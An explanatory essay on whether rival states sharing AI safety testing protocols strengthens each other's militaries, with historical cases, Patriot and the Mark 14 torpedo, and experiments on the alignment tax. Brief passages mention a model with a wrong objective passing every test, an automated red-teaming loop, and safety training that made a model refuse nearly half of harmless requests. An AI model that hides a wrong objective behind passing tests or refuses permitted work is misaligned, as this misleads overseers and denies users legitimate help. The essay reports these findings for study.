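# Sharing AI safety testing protocols between rival powers: does it make the rival's systems more effective?

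## What rivals might share about AI testing, and the arguments for and against

Some researchers suggest that rival powers, above all the United States and China, share AI safety testing protocols to help prevent accidents. Armed forces are adding AI to drones, surveillance and command staffs, and a system that fails during a crisis could harm another country or start fighting that neither government wanted. The usual objection is that a well-tested system is also a better weapon, so the state that gives the help (the sharer) strengthens the military of the rival that receives it (the recipient).

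### How militaries test AI

Test and evaluation is how a developer or a military finds out whether a system does what it should and where it fails. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges those data against stated criteria. Someone then has to decide whether to field the system, usually an authority outside the test organization that also weighs cost, schedule and military need. A rival that receives a good test method still makes that decision itself.

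Reliability and effectiveness are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often a system does what its owner intends in the conditions where it is used. Effectiveness is how much it helps its owner achieve military aims against an opponent. A drone can fly every mission as ordered and still contribute little if the enemy has moved underground.

Testers can evaluate most machines under just a sample of conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft. A few limits on altitude, cruising speed and weather describe its performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it works properly. Behavior inside those limits generally changes smoothly, so a crew that has flown at two altitudes can estimate what will happen between them. Testers know from physics where to expect exceptions,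 such as abrupt changes near the speed of sound.

This method does not work for neural networks. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, which a tester can read. A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units with adjustable weights. Developers show it many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up applying, and the weights, which can number in the billions for a language model, generally have no clear meaning. The Department of Defense gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components: their outputs are unpredictable in practice, they react strongly to small input changes, some are too complex and opaque to inspect, they have very many parameters, and they depend in complicated ways on their training data.

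A neural network can fail in the middle of its operating range as well as at the edges, and in most cases testers have no theory to predict where. For example, a navy's network for telling warships from fishing boats in drone pictures may do well in clear weather and in thick haze but fail in light haze, which a tester used to aircraft would not expect. Test plans that interpolate between sampled points therefore tend to overstate how predictable the network is. US test officials recommend measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A planned sample may be enough to measure the average. To find the worst case, testers run a search in which each result determines the next input, much as an opponent would probe for a weak spot. Even a failure they have found may be hard to repeat, since nobody can recreate a view of the sea down to the last pixel. *Rethinking Technological Readiness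 in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) similarly contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures can depend on context.

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools and a stored memory, make testing harder. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and found eight assumptions about the tested system that agents weaken. One is that test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system. An agent that tracks ship movements from one watch to the next also retains its own earlier inferences, so it may behave differently after a month even though nobody has changed the software and nothing has prompted a new test. They reasoned from the properties of agents and ran no experiments, and they worked mainly from public documents, so secret practice may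 be more advanced. Militaries are buying such agents anyway. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Knowledge of how to test agents is scarce, so it is valuable to a rival and its owner has a reason to guard it.

### What a state could share

"Sharing a testing protocol" could mean anything from a remark at a conference to a seat at a missile range. The possibilities form a ladder, on which the sharer hands over something more concrete at each rung. In the case of the navy's ship-recognition network, the rungs would look like this:

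1. A general concept. The navy tells its rival that it tests for the worst case as well as the average.
2. A safety standard, which is an agreed statement of the properties a system must have or the outcomes it must meet, without the method for getting there. The network must pass doubtful cases to a human operator.
3. A testing protocol, which is a written procedure saying what testers examine, under which conditions, and what counts as passing. It lays down how many pictures they use, in which weather, how they search for failures and how many errors they accept.
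4. Testing tools: the software, simulators and labeled pictures with which testers carry out the procedure.
5. Test results: error rates and known weaknesses, such as a tendency to take trawlers for frigates in fog.
6. Access to a test range. Test-range transparency runs from letting the rival know of a trial, through letting its officers watch, to letting them take measurements.

States and researchers already do some of this, often without a rival in mind. At the most basic level, American and Chinese experts have released reports on AI terminology through a dialogue involving the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The US directive on autonomous weapons includes a safety standard that requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's intent, obtain further orders, or break off. The standard specifies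 the outcome and leaves engineers to find the means. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "protocol" for both procedures and outcomes, and consider outcomes more suitable for coordination between governments.

Much of the American procedure for testing AI is public, so rivals such as China and Russia can already read it. The Department of Defense (2024) cleared for release a manual with procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In 2025 it put no limit on the distribution of its guidebook on AI or of a companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

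Countries also share testing tools. Bucknall and colleagues mention Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, evaluation platforms that an international network of AI safety institutes used in a pilot test. The UK Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a military counterpart, where suppliers test their models against defense uses on a secure, standardized platform.

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposes exchanging results from red teaming, in which people use a model as a bad actor would to see what it can do, and from evaluations, which measure a model's abilities and safety. Both depend on elicitation, the techniques a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Shoker and colleagues expect sharing these results to reveal a model's abilities with less risk of revealing how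 its developer built it. They also see a benefit in a crisis, because a government that has already disclosed a weakness may be more credible when it blames an incident on a malfunction.

Access has older precedents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) mentions foreign observers at military exercises and on-site monitoring of technology. During the Cold War, American and Soviet specialists worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Visits can also pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working together and can't get from documents. Some exposure happens without consent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a policy document of January 2026, counts satellite surveillance among the present threats to the security of real-world testing.

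### Confidence-building measures and four proposals on testing

An exchange of this kind between rivals can serve as a confidence-building measure, which means sharing information, notice or access to prevent war by misunderstanding, without limiting weapons. The idea rose to prominence after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and on rules for naval encounters in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount this history in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They call the later record mixed. Border measures between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, though they probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally avoided firearms.

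Horowitz and Scharre then apply the idea to AI. They fear that competition will tempt militaries to cut testing short and field immature systems, because each expects the other to do so first. Four of their proposals address this risk.

- National leaders could publicly emphasize the importance of testing military AI. Such statements carry more weight when governments also invest in test institutions.
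- Governments could publish details of their testing processes without revealing what particular systems can do. The United States does something similar with legal reviews of weapons: it urges other states to hold them but does not share its own.
- States could promote international standards for testing military AI. Nobody could enforce or verify them, but they would give like-minded states something to rally around.
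- Civilian scientists from rival countries could do safety research together, in the spirit of the American-Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975.

Horowitz and Scharre offer these as ideas to examine, not recommendations. They see little downside to public statements. The more the other three succeed, the greater their drawback, because a rival that learns to test well or make its AI safer may field more effective weapons. A state can reduce this risk by describing only its bureaucratic process or by choosing the research topics carefully. They leave open whether a rival's better AI or its unsafe AI is the greater danger. Imbrie and Kania describe the same trade-off in a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Cooperation on safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation, but it may also let competitors deploy military AI more quickly and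 effectively.

### The argument against sharing

Safety technology is any device, training method or procedure meant to prevent accidental, unauthorized or unintended behavior. A testing protocol is one example. The case against sharing it runs as follows:

1. Safety technology makes systems more effective.
2. Sharing transfers that gain to a rival that lacks it.
3. Sharing also exposes the sharer.
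4. These losses exceed what the sharer gains from fewer accidents.

The conclusion is that a state should keep its safety technology to itself.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Developers use human ratings to train models toward safe answers, and the same technique trains models toward whatever else the raters prefer. A test that measures how well a model conducts cyberattacks can help train it to conduct them. Research into the inner workings of networks, which people pursue largely to check that models are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. A capability gain that comes as a side effect of making a system safer is called a capability externality. Military testing improves performance more directly, because engineers repair the faults that testers find and the weapon works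 better. British defense officials want testing to supply "battle-winning insight", and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) treats safety and effectiveness as a single aim for the Pentagon's testers. Shoker and colleagues (2023) instead regard performance and safety as separate lines of research: a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain bomb-building is a safety measure. On that view, a state could share its safety research and withhold its research on performance.

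The second premise is that the recipient lacks the gain and would not soon reach it alone. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that advances the whole field from cooperation that improves a rival's position relative to the leader, and only the latter fits this premise. RAND concedes that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

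Sharing could also make a state's own systems less secure. Joint work on AI threats to power grids or networks, for instance, may require a state to describe its own systems, and a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. Test results can also reveal weaknesses. An opponent who knows that the navy's AI misidentifies ships in fog can wait for fog. These risks would count against sharing even if safety technology didn't make a rival's systems more effective.

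### The argument for sharing

The case on the other side also has four steps:

1. A rival's accident can harm the sharer.
2. Better testing lowers that risk.
3. The rival will adopt what it is given.
4. It will not cancel the gain by taking more risks.

If all four hold, sharing makes the sharer safer from its rival's accidents.

The harm in the first premise can be direct, as when a rival's drone fires on the sharer's ship. It can also come from inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or widens though neither side's leaders intended it. In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, an autonomous vessel opens fire in disputed waters, and the other government has to guess whether anyone ordered the attack. If the vessel has lost its communication link, its own commanders cannot call it back. RAND's authors also include civilian disasters, since a large accident in China could affect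 other countries.

Better testing should lower the risk by finding failures before they surface in a crisis, but it is uncertain how far it can do this for the newest systems. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent's test results may meet every procedural requirement and still not justify conclusions about how it will behave in the field.

The remaining two premises concern the recipient's conduct. A state may read a rival's protocol and ignore it, out of suspicion or haste. The UK Ministry of Defence expects adversaries to tolerate more safety and ethical risk in their testing than Britain does. But CISS notes that China and the United States have announced the resumption of their official dialogue on AI, and the 2026 talks offer some evidence of what each will accept. Even a state that adopts the protocol may take more risks because the protocol makes each one smaller, an effect called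 risk compensation. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster with seatbelts and good brakes. American officials had the same worry about giving Pakistan permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

### Which premises are factual

Seven of the eight premises are claims of fact, but some are much harder to check than others. Researchers can test by experiment whether a particular safety technique improves a particular model's performance. Predictions about whether a rival government will adopt a protocol, or grow bolder once it has, must rely on history, formal models of how states behave, and the record of negotiations.

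The exception is the claim that the losses exceed the gains. It depends partly on facts, namely how much stronger the rival becomes and how much rarer its accidents become. It also depends on a value judgment about how much extra risk of losing a deliberate war a state should accept for a given reduction in the risk of an accidental one. Two officials who agree on all the facts could still disagree about that, and about whose losses count. The argument against sharing includes only the sharer's losses, but an accidental war would also kill people in the recipient state and perhaps in countries outside the rivalry.

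The argument for sharing also needs a judgment of the same kind, but none of its four premises contains one. At most, they show that sharing would reduce the danger from a rival's accidents. To conclude that a state should share, supporters must add that this reduction outweighs the harm of sharing, which amounts to denying the last premise of the argument against. Apart from that disagreement, the two arguments are compatible, because the same protocol could make a rival's navy more dangerous in battle and less likely to sink a ship by mistake.

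## When making a weapon safer also makes it more effective

The argument against sharing assumes that safety technology makes systems more effective. Some of it does. A radar system that is better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles protects pilots and saves interceptors for real targets. But a rule that keeps a drone out of a disputed bay makes the drone less useful to a commander who wants it there. Distinguishing safety from reliability and effectiveness helps show which technologies fit the assumption.

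A system's safety depends on how much harm it causes when it does not do what its owner intends. A drone that fails to take off one morning in five is unreliable but fairly safe, while one that goes wrong only once in ten thousand flights is very reliable but not safe at all if it goes wrong by attacking an airliner. A weapon can also be safe but ineffective, like a missile that never leaves its bunker.

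### Restraints, repairs and assurances

Safety technologies come in three kinds, which differ in what they do to effectiveness.

- **Restraints** prevent a system from doing something its owner might at some point want it to do. Examples are a coded lock, a no-go area and a rule that a human must approve each shot. They cost time or targets.
- **Repairs** remove errors that are dangerous and also militarily useless. A drone that resists spoofing, in which an enemy feeds it false signals, is less likely to stray over a border and more likely to reach its target.
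- **Assurances** leave the system as it is but give commanders a reason to use it. An army may keep an autonomous vehicle in its hangar for fear of accidents. If a test convinces the army to let the vehicle out, it has gained a weapon.

Assurances may matter more as AI improves. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), trust may replace ability as the main limit on how much access and authority armed forces give to AI models. How much an assurance adds to a military's strength depends on how cautious that military is. The Pentagon said in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system pursues the objectives its users intend. A military that thinks this way will field some systems without assurances, so a good test result adds less to its strength than it would to a more cautious military's.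 A bad result from an honest test can also keep a system out of service.

A device can belong to more than one kind. A lock is a restraint, but a government that trusts its locks may send weapons to distant units it would not otherwise trust with them. Software that keeps a drone out of no-go areas needs accurate navigation, which also helps the drone find its target. In that case, the sharer can hand over a map of the no-go areas, which would give the rival almost no military skill, and keep back the navigation software, which would give it a good deal.

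### Five technologies in peacetime, crisis and war

Whether the sharer wants its rival to have a technology also depends on relations between the two. In peacetime, their forces pass each other at sea and in the air without intending to fight. In a crisis, both forces are on alert, and each government watches the other for signs of an attack. In a war, the forces are trying to destroy each other. The table shows whether the sharer would likely want its rival to have each of five technologies.

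| Would the sharer want its rival to have it? | Kind | Peacetime | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Restraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall link on a drone | Restraint, partly repair | Yes | Yes, above all | Mixed |
| Geographic limit | Restraint | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the rival may remove it |
| Test that finds misidentified targets | Repair | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Test of how far to trust a system without communications | Assurance | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Only if the result is bad |

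The coded lock is the easiest case, because the sharer never wants a rival's officer to fire without orders. In war the lock may also help the sharer, since units that have lost touch with headquarters cannot get the code to fire. A recipient that foresees this may refuse the lock, or hand out the codes early in a crisis.

A recall link is harder to judge. Horowitz and Scharre note in their CNAS paper that militaries want autonomous drones partly because the drones can keep operating after losing contact. Without a link, fighting could continue after leaders have agreed on a cease-fire. In the War of 1812, slow communications led soldiers to fight the Battle of New Orleans after the peace treaty was signed. The sharer therefore wants the rival to have the link before a war and at the end of one. During the fighting, though, the link also lets the rival send its drones to better targets. A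 channel that carries only the order to return would keep most of the safety benefit and give the rival less military advantage.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest geographic limits that would keep drones out of demilitarized zones, airliner routes and areas where territorial claims overlap. Other countries can observe whether a drone stays out, even though they cannot inspect its code. If war comes, the rival can delete the limit from its software and fight as it would have anyway, so the sharer loses nothing by proposing it. The obstacle is getting agreement, because keeping one's drones out of disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to those waters, which are where an incident is most likely to escalate.

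War most weakens the case for sharing a test when the test finds misidentified targets. Before a war, the rival could mistakenly shoot down the sharer's patrol aircraft or a passenger plane. Once the two are fighting, some of the rival's mistakes hit its own forces, and every missile it wastes on a decoy is one fewer it can fire at the sharer. The sharer would still want the rival to recognize hospitals and neutral ships.

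In the last case, the effect of sharing depends on a test result that the sharer does not know in advance. Suppose the rival's navy uses the test to find out how long an unmanned boat behaves as intended after it loses contact. If the boat goes astray within an hour, the navy will probably keep it close to home, which suits the sharer in both peace and war. If it behaves as intended for a week, the navy can send it far out to sea. The boat is then less likely to start an incident by mistake, but nobody can recall it in a crisis, and jamming will not stop it in a war. The rival might also send out so many more boats that the total risk of an accidental incident rises.

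Most of these differences depend on who suffers from the rival's errors and whether the rival can undo the measure when war begins. The rival can switch off a restraint, but it has no reason to undo a repair, and the sharer cannot take the repair back. The time a test takes also matters. Horowitz and Scharre see little downside to extra testing in peacetime, while in wartime commanders may accept more risk to field a system sooner. A recipient could therefore drop a shared protocol on the first day of a war and still fight with weapons that the protocol had helped it improve.

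### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.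 The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded query from the ground, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had no wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

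Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this went wrong. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that the crews prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18. This precaution had depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

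Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two losses in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, and by that measure Patriot was highly reliable. It also stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and probably all of them. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very small chance of error per flight was enough to kill people.

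The errors also made Patriot less useful militarily. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Commanders imposed this restriction because the Army had failed to fix an identification error. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission. In Hawley's judgment, the decision took Patriot "out of the fight", and it was only by luck that no more ballistic missiles came. This case supports the premise that safety technology makes systems more effective, since better identification would have saved three lives and kept Patriot in use.

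Some of the possible remedies, however, risked making the weapon less effective against missiles. Narrower criteria for what counts as a missile spare more aircraft, but criteria that are too narrow will let a missile through. Better information, from working identification equipment and a link to the wider air picture, reduces both kinds of error. The Defense Science Board task force asked for better information and more operator control. More operator control restrains the weapon, and the task force acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would call for the largely automatic operation it wanted to change.

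The Army already had the test results, so more testing alone would not have prevented the shootdowns. The coded identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had won enough support to fix it properly. Hawley found that Patriot had also misclassified aircraft in a series of operational tests. Developers did not fully correct the software, and the crews' training did not cover the problem. A rival that receives a good testing protocol likewise gains little if it does not act on the results.

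### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War, did not work properly for much of the war. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) identifies three root causes, which masked one another. The US Navy needed 21 months of war to find and correct them.

The torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the navy's Bureau of Ordnance, testers missed this because their depth recorder had the same error as the torpedo's depth control. Both devices worked by water pressure, and both sat where the pressure differed from that at the torpedo's true depth, so the records looked right. When testers fired torpedoes through nets and got a different answer, they believed the recorder. They also used practice heads that were lighter than the newer warheads. In fleet exercises, crews set their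 torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody asked how far under they ran.

The second fault was in a secret magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's hull, where there was no armor. The bureau sank an old submarine with it in 1926 and did no other destructive test of it before the war. According to *Torpedoes*, the first shot sank the submarine. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots, one of which passed under the hull without effect. Either way, this was very little evidence for equipping a fleet. In combat, many torpedoes exploded too early. The submariners estimated about 10 percent, and the bureau estimated no more than 2 percent.

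When commanders switched off the magnetic exploder in the summer of 1943, a third fault became clear. A square hit, the best shot a submarine could make, put so much friction on the firing pin that the warhead often failed to explode. That July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese oiler and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. Submariners at Pearl Harbor then found the problem with simple tests, firing torpedoes into a cliff and dropping warheads onto steel plates. A lighter pin largely solved it.

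Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes that the US Navy, short of money and torpedoes, never fired a production model at a real target before the war. Japan did extensive live-fire tests. By the time American net tests proved in 1942 that the Mark 14 ran deeper than set, submarines in the Pacific had fired over 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success. By early 1944 the corrected Mark 14 was very reliable.

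It is hard to say how much of the later success came from the corrections. American submarines sank far more Japanese shipping in 1943 and 1944 than in 1942, but they also received better search radar. *Torpedoes* also maintains that the Mark 14 was getting better results than British or German torpedoes even before the depth problem was solved.

Suppose that in 1938 a Japanese officer had advised the Americans to test their standard torpedoes by firing them, with live warheads, at old ships. This advice is a general concept that reveals no design, the least that one state can share with another about testing. Yet if the navy had followed it, American submarines might have started the war with a working weapon, and Japan would have lost more ships in 1942. The bureau's chief eventually issued a very similar order, that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests as close as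 possible to battle conditions.

Japan would have gained almost nothing by helping the United States fix its Mark 14 torpedo. The torpedo's main faults made it fail to sink the ships its crews aimed at, not attack the wrong ones, so correcting them would not have made an accidental clash between the two navies any less likely. This is a strong case against sharing, but it also suggests how a sharer can choose among tests. Tests for duds help a rival in war and do little for anyone else, whereas tests for attacks on the wrong target also protect the sharer in peacetime. A sharer can make this choice only with specific protocols, because general advice to test under realistic conditions will expose both kinds of fault.

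The Americans might well have ignored the officer. In 1938, after a destroyer exercise in water 90 feet deep, torpedoes surfaced covered in mud, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In 1940 a Japanese informant described Japan's new long-range torpedo to the US naval attaché in Tokyo. The bureau dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than its own.

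### Why a rival's faulty weapons are not harmless

A faulty weapon can do harm instead of simply failing to work, so the Mark 14 does not show that a state should leave its rival's weapons faulty. Patriot has failed in both ways. In 1991, as CNAS recalls in *Off Target*, an error in a battery's timing software kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003, Patriot fired at aircraft it should not have targeted.

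Torpedoes could be unpredictable too. The Mark 14 tended to run in circles, which endangered the submarine that fired it. Cox knows of no American submarine that a Mark 14 sank this way, but the USS *Tang* sank in October 1944 when one of its own torpedoes, a newer model called the Mark 18, circled back and hit it. The Mark 14's faults also sometimes cancelled out. For example, a torpedo aimed at the side of a Japanese ship could run too deep, pass underneath, and still damage the ship because the magnetic exploder went off.

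The sharer cannot choose when its rival's faults will appear. If the rival's network mistakes fishing boats for warships in fog, the rival may waste missiles in a war, but the network could make the same mistake in peacetime. Forces spend many more days near each other in peace than in war, although they fire far less often. This argument supports helping a rival find faults like Patriot's, which can lead to an unintended attack, but it does little to justify helping a rival find its duds.

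### Safety tests that make an unsafe system look ready

The arguments for and against sharing both depend on safety tests measuring safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, dispute that much of the testing AI developers now do measures safety. They argue that safety language has lowered the standards AI must meet for military use.

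In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept for a given use. Engineers turn that into a threshold, such as how often a protective system may fail when needed. On one common scale, the limit ranges from one failure in 10 demands to one in 10,000. The developer then presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Aviation authorities, for instance, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

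Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have kept this vocabulary but changed its meaning, a practice they call "safety revisionism". A "safety case" may now rest on a claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a number or defining catastrophe. General benchmarks replace tests for a specific military task. Officials who recognize the terms may then approve a system that has never met a threshold. Khlaaf and West point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating large general-purpose models in defense. By their account, it evaluated broad capabilities instead of building on traditional safety practice, and it ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation.

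If Khlaaf and West are right, a shared test could give false assurance. The recipient would field its systems sooner without having made them safer or better, and the sharer would face a rival with a larger number of poorly tested AI systems in the field. For such tests, both the premise that safety technology makes systems more effective and the claim that better testing lowers the risk of accidents would be false. Khlaaf and West base their criticism on definitions and policy documents and did not count how many systems officials had approved on weak evidence, so the size of the problem is unknown. There is still a technical reason to take it seriously, because, as CNAS explains in *Off Target*, a model that has learned the wrong objective can pass every test in which the wrong objective and the right one lead to the same behavior.

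Older military testing does not guarantee that a weapon will work properly either. The Mark 14 torpedo had years of good test records, and the Army knew about Patriot's errors before the war. But the criticism does suggest that a useful protocol would set error limits for specific conditions. A rival's admiral can act on a limit of, say, one mistaken attack in 100,000 encounters in fog with fishing boats nearby, but would learn much less from a general safety score.

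## What experiments on AI models show about safety and performance

Researchers can test how a safety method affects an AI model's performance by comparing the model with and without it, which they can't do for a past event such as the Patriot's use in the invasion of Iraq. They apply the method to a copy of the model, then give the original and the copy the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If the copy scores higher, the method has a capability externality, and a state that shares it also gives the rival some added performance. If the copy scores lower, researchers call the loss an alignment tax or safety tax. Benchmark scores measure how well a model does a task, which is not the same as military effectiveness.

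### Training on human feedback

Most chatbots learn part of their behavior from human ratings. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

Early experiments found that training language models on human feedback could either lower or raise their performance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT models to those of the earlier GPT-3. The new models did worse on some public language benchmarks, though a change to the training procedure reduced the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that the effect depended on model size. Small models did much worse on many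 tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved on language tasks given without worked examples, and did as well as before on tasks given with a few. Models already trained to write computer code got better at it.

The programming gain is a capability externality, but it probably came from the helpfulness part of the training rather than the safety part. Bai and colleagues collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness and found the two goals in tension. They suggest that the models programmed better because they had become better at following instructions, which people reward when they rate helpfulness. A state could therefore share its harmlessness data, such as examples of requests to refuse, and keep its helpfulness ratings private.

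Later work looked for ways to keep the safety and lose less performance. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the performance loss grew as training raised the rating score, and the best compromise was to average the model's weights from before and after training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes earlier, adding synthetic texts on alignment to the data from which a model first learns language, with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities.

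### Safety training of reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding safety training after a model has learned to reason this way. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version, a short, fixed thought preceded each refusal. This cut harmful answers from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. That was lower than the 40.8 percent its predecessor scored before it was trained to reason at length. In the other version, a long chain of reasoning preceded each refusal. Accuracy fell only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of requests.

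The size of the loss also seems to depend on how well the safety data fit the model. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science benchmark when it trained on the long refusals. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the refusals. If so, safety data that suit the sharer's models could reduce performance more in the recipient's models.

Researchers have since tried to remove the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead correct each training step. At every step, the safety data call for a change to the weights in some direction, $g_s$, and a set of reasoning problems calls for a change in another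 direction, $g_r$. If the two partly oppose each other, their inner product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is negative, and the method replaces the safety step with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This removes the part of the safety step that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. The protection is exact only for very small steps, so some loss of reasoning ability can still build up.

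Sun and colleagues used the method to train models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. The models' average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests changed little, by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. The 7-billion model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93 percent. A version trained without the correction scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test. They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but measured the change in its general ability with only one knowledge test, on which its score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

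Safety training hurt the 7-billion-parameter model in a different way, by making it refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested it with harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 4.7 percent of them, and the safety-trained one refused 47.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training cut refusals to 22.3 percent but slightly weakened protection against harmful requests. Tests of mathematics or coding do not detect this problem, though a commander who wants answers would notice it.

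*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a recipient might do with a testing protocol, because its method is a loop of testing and repair. Automated attackers look for prompts that produce unsafe answers. Successful attacks become training data, and the system accepts a retrained model only if it is safer and still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original. The loop repeats until no new version passes. Zheng and colleagues then tried a kind of attack the loop had not used, in which several AI agents adapt their approach over a long conversation.

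| Model | Successful attacks, before and after | Science questions right, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% → 17.0% | 83.8% → 86.9% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% → 37.7% | 87.4% → 88.4% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% | 88.4% → 85.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% → 27.7% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 96.0% → 93.2% |

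Three of the four models improved on the science test, but this is weak evidence that safety work also raises capability. The test has 198 questions, so the models gained only two to six more right answers, and Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison once. All four models also became slightly worse at following instructions. A rival that ran such a loop would get much safer chatbots of about the same ability. It would also learn the attack methods, which are a form of elicitation it could copy.

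Some safety training seems to make models better at hard reasoning. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* is one of several methods with this effect, and the 2026 paper of that name attributes the gain to high-quality worked reasoning in the training data. A state that wants to share safety methods without improving the performance of a rival's models would therefore need to check what else the training data contains.

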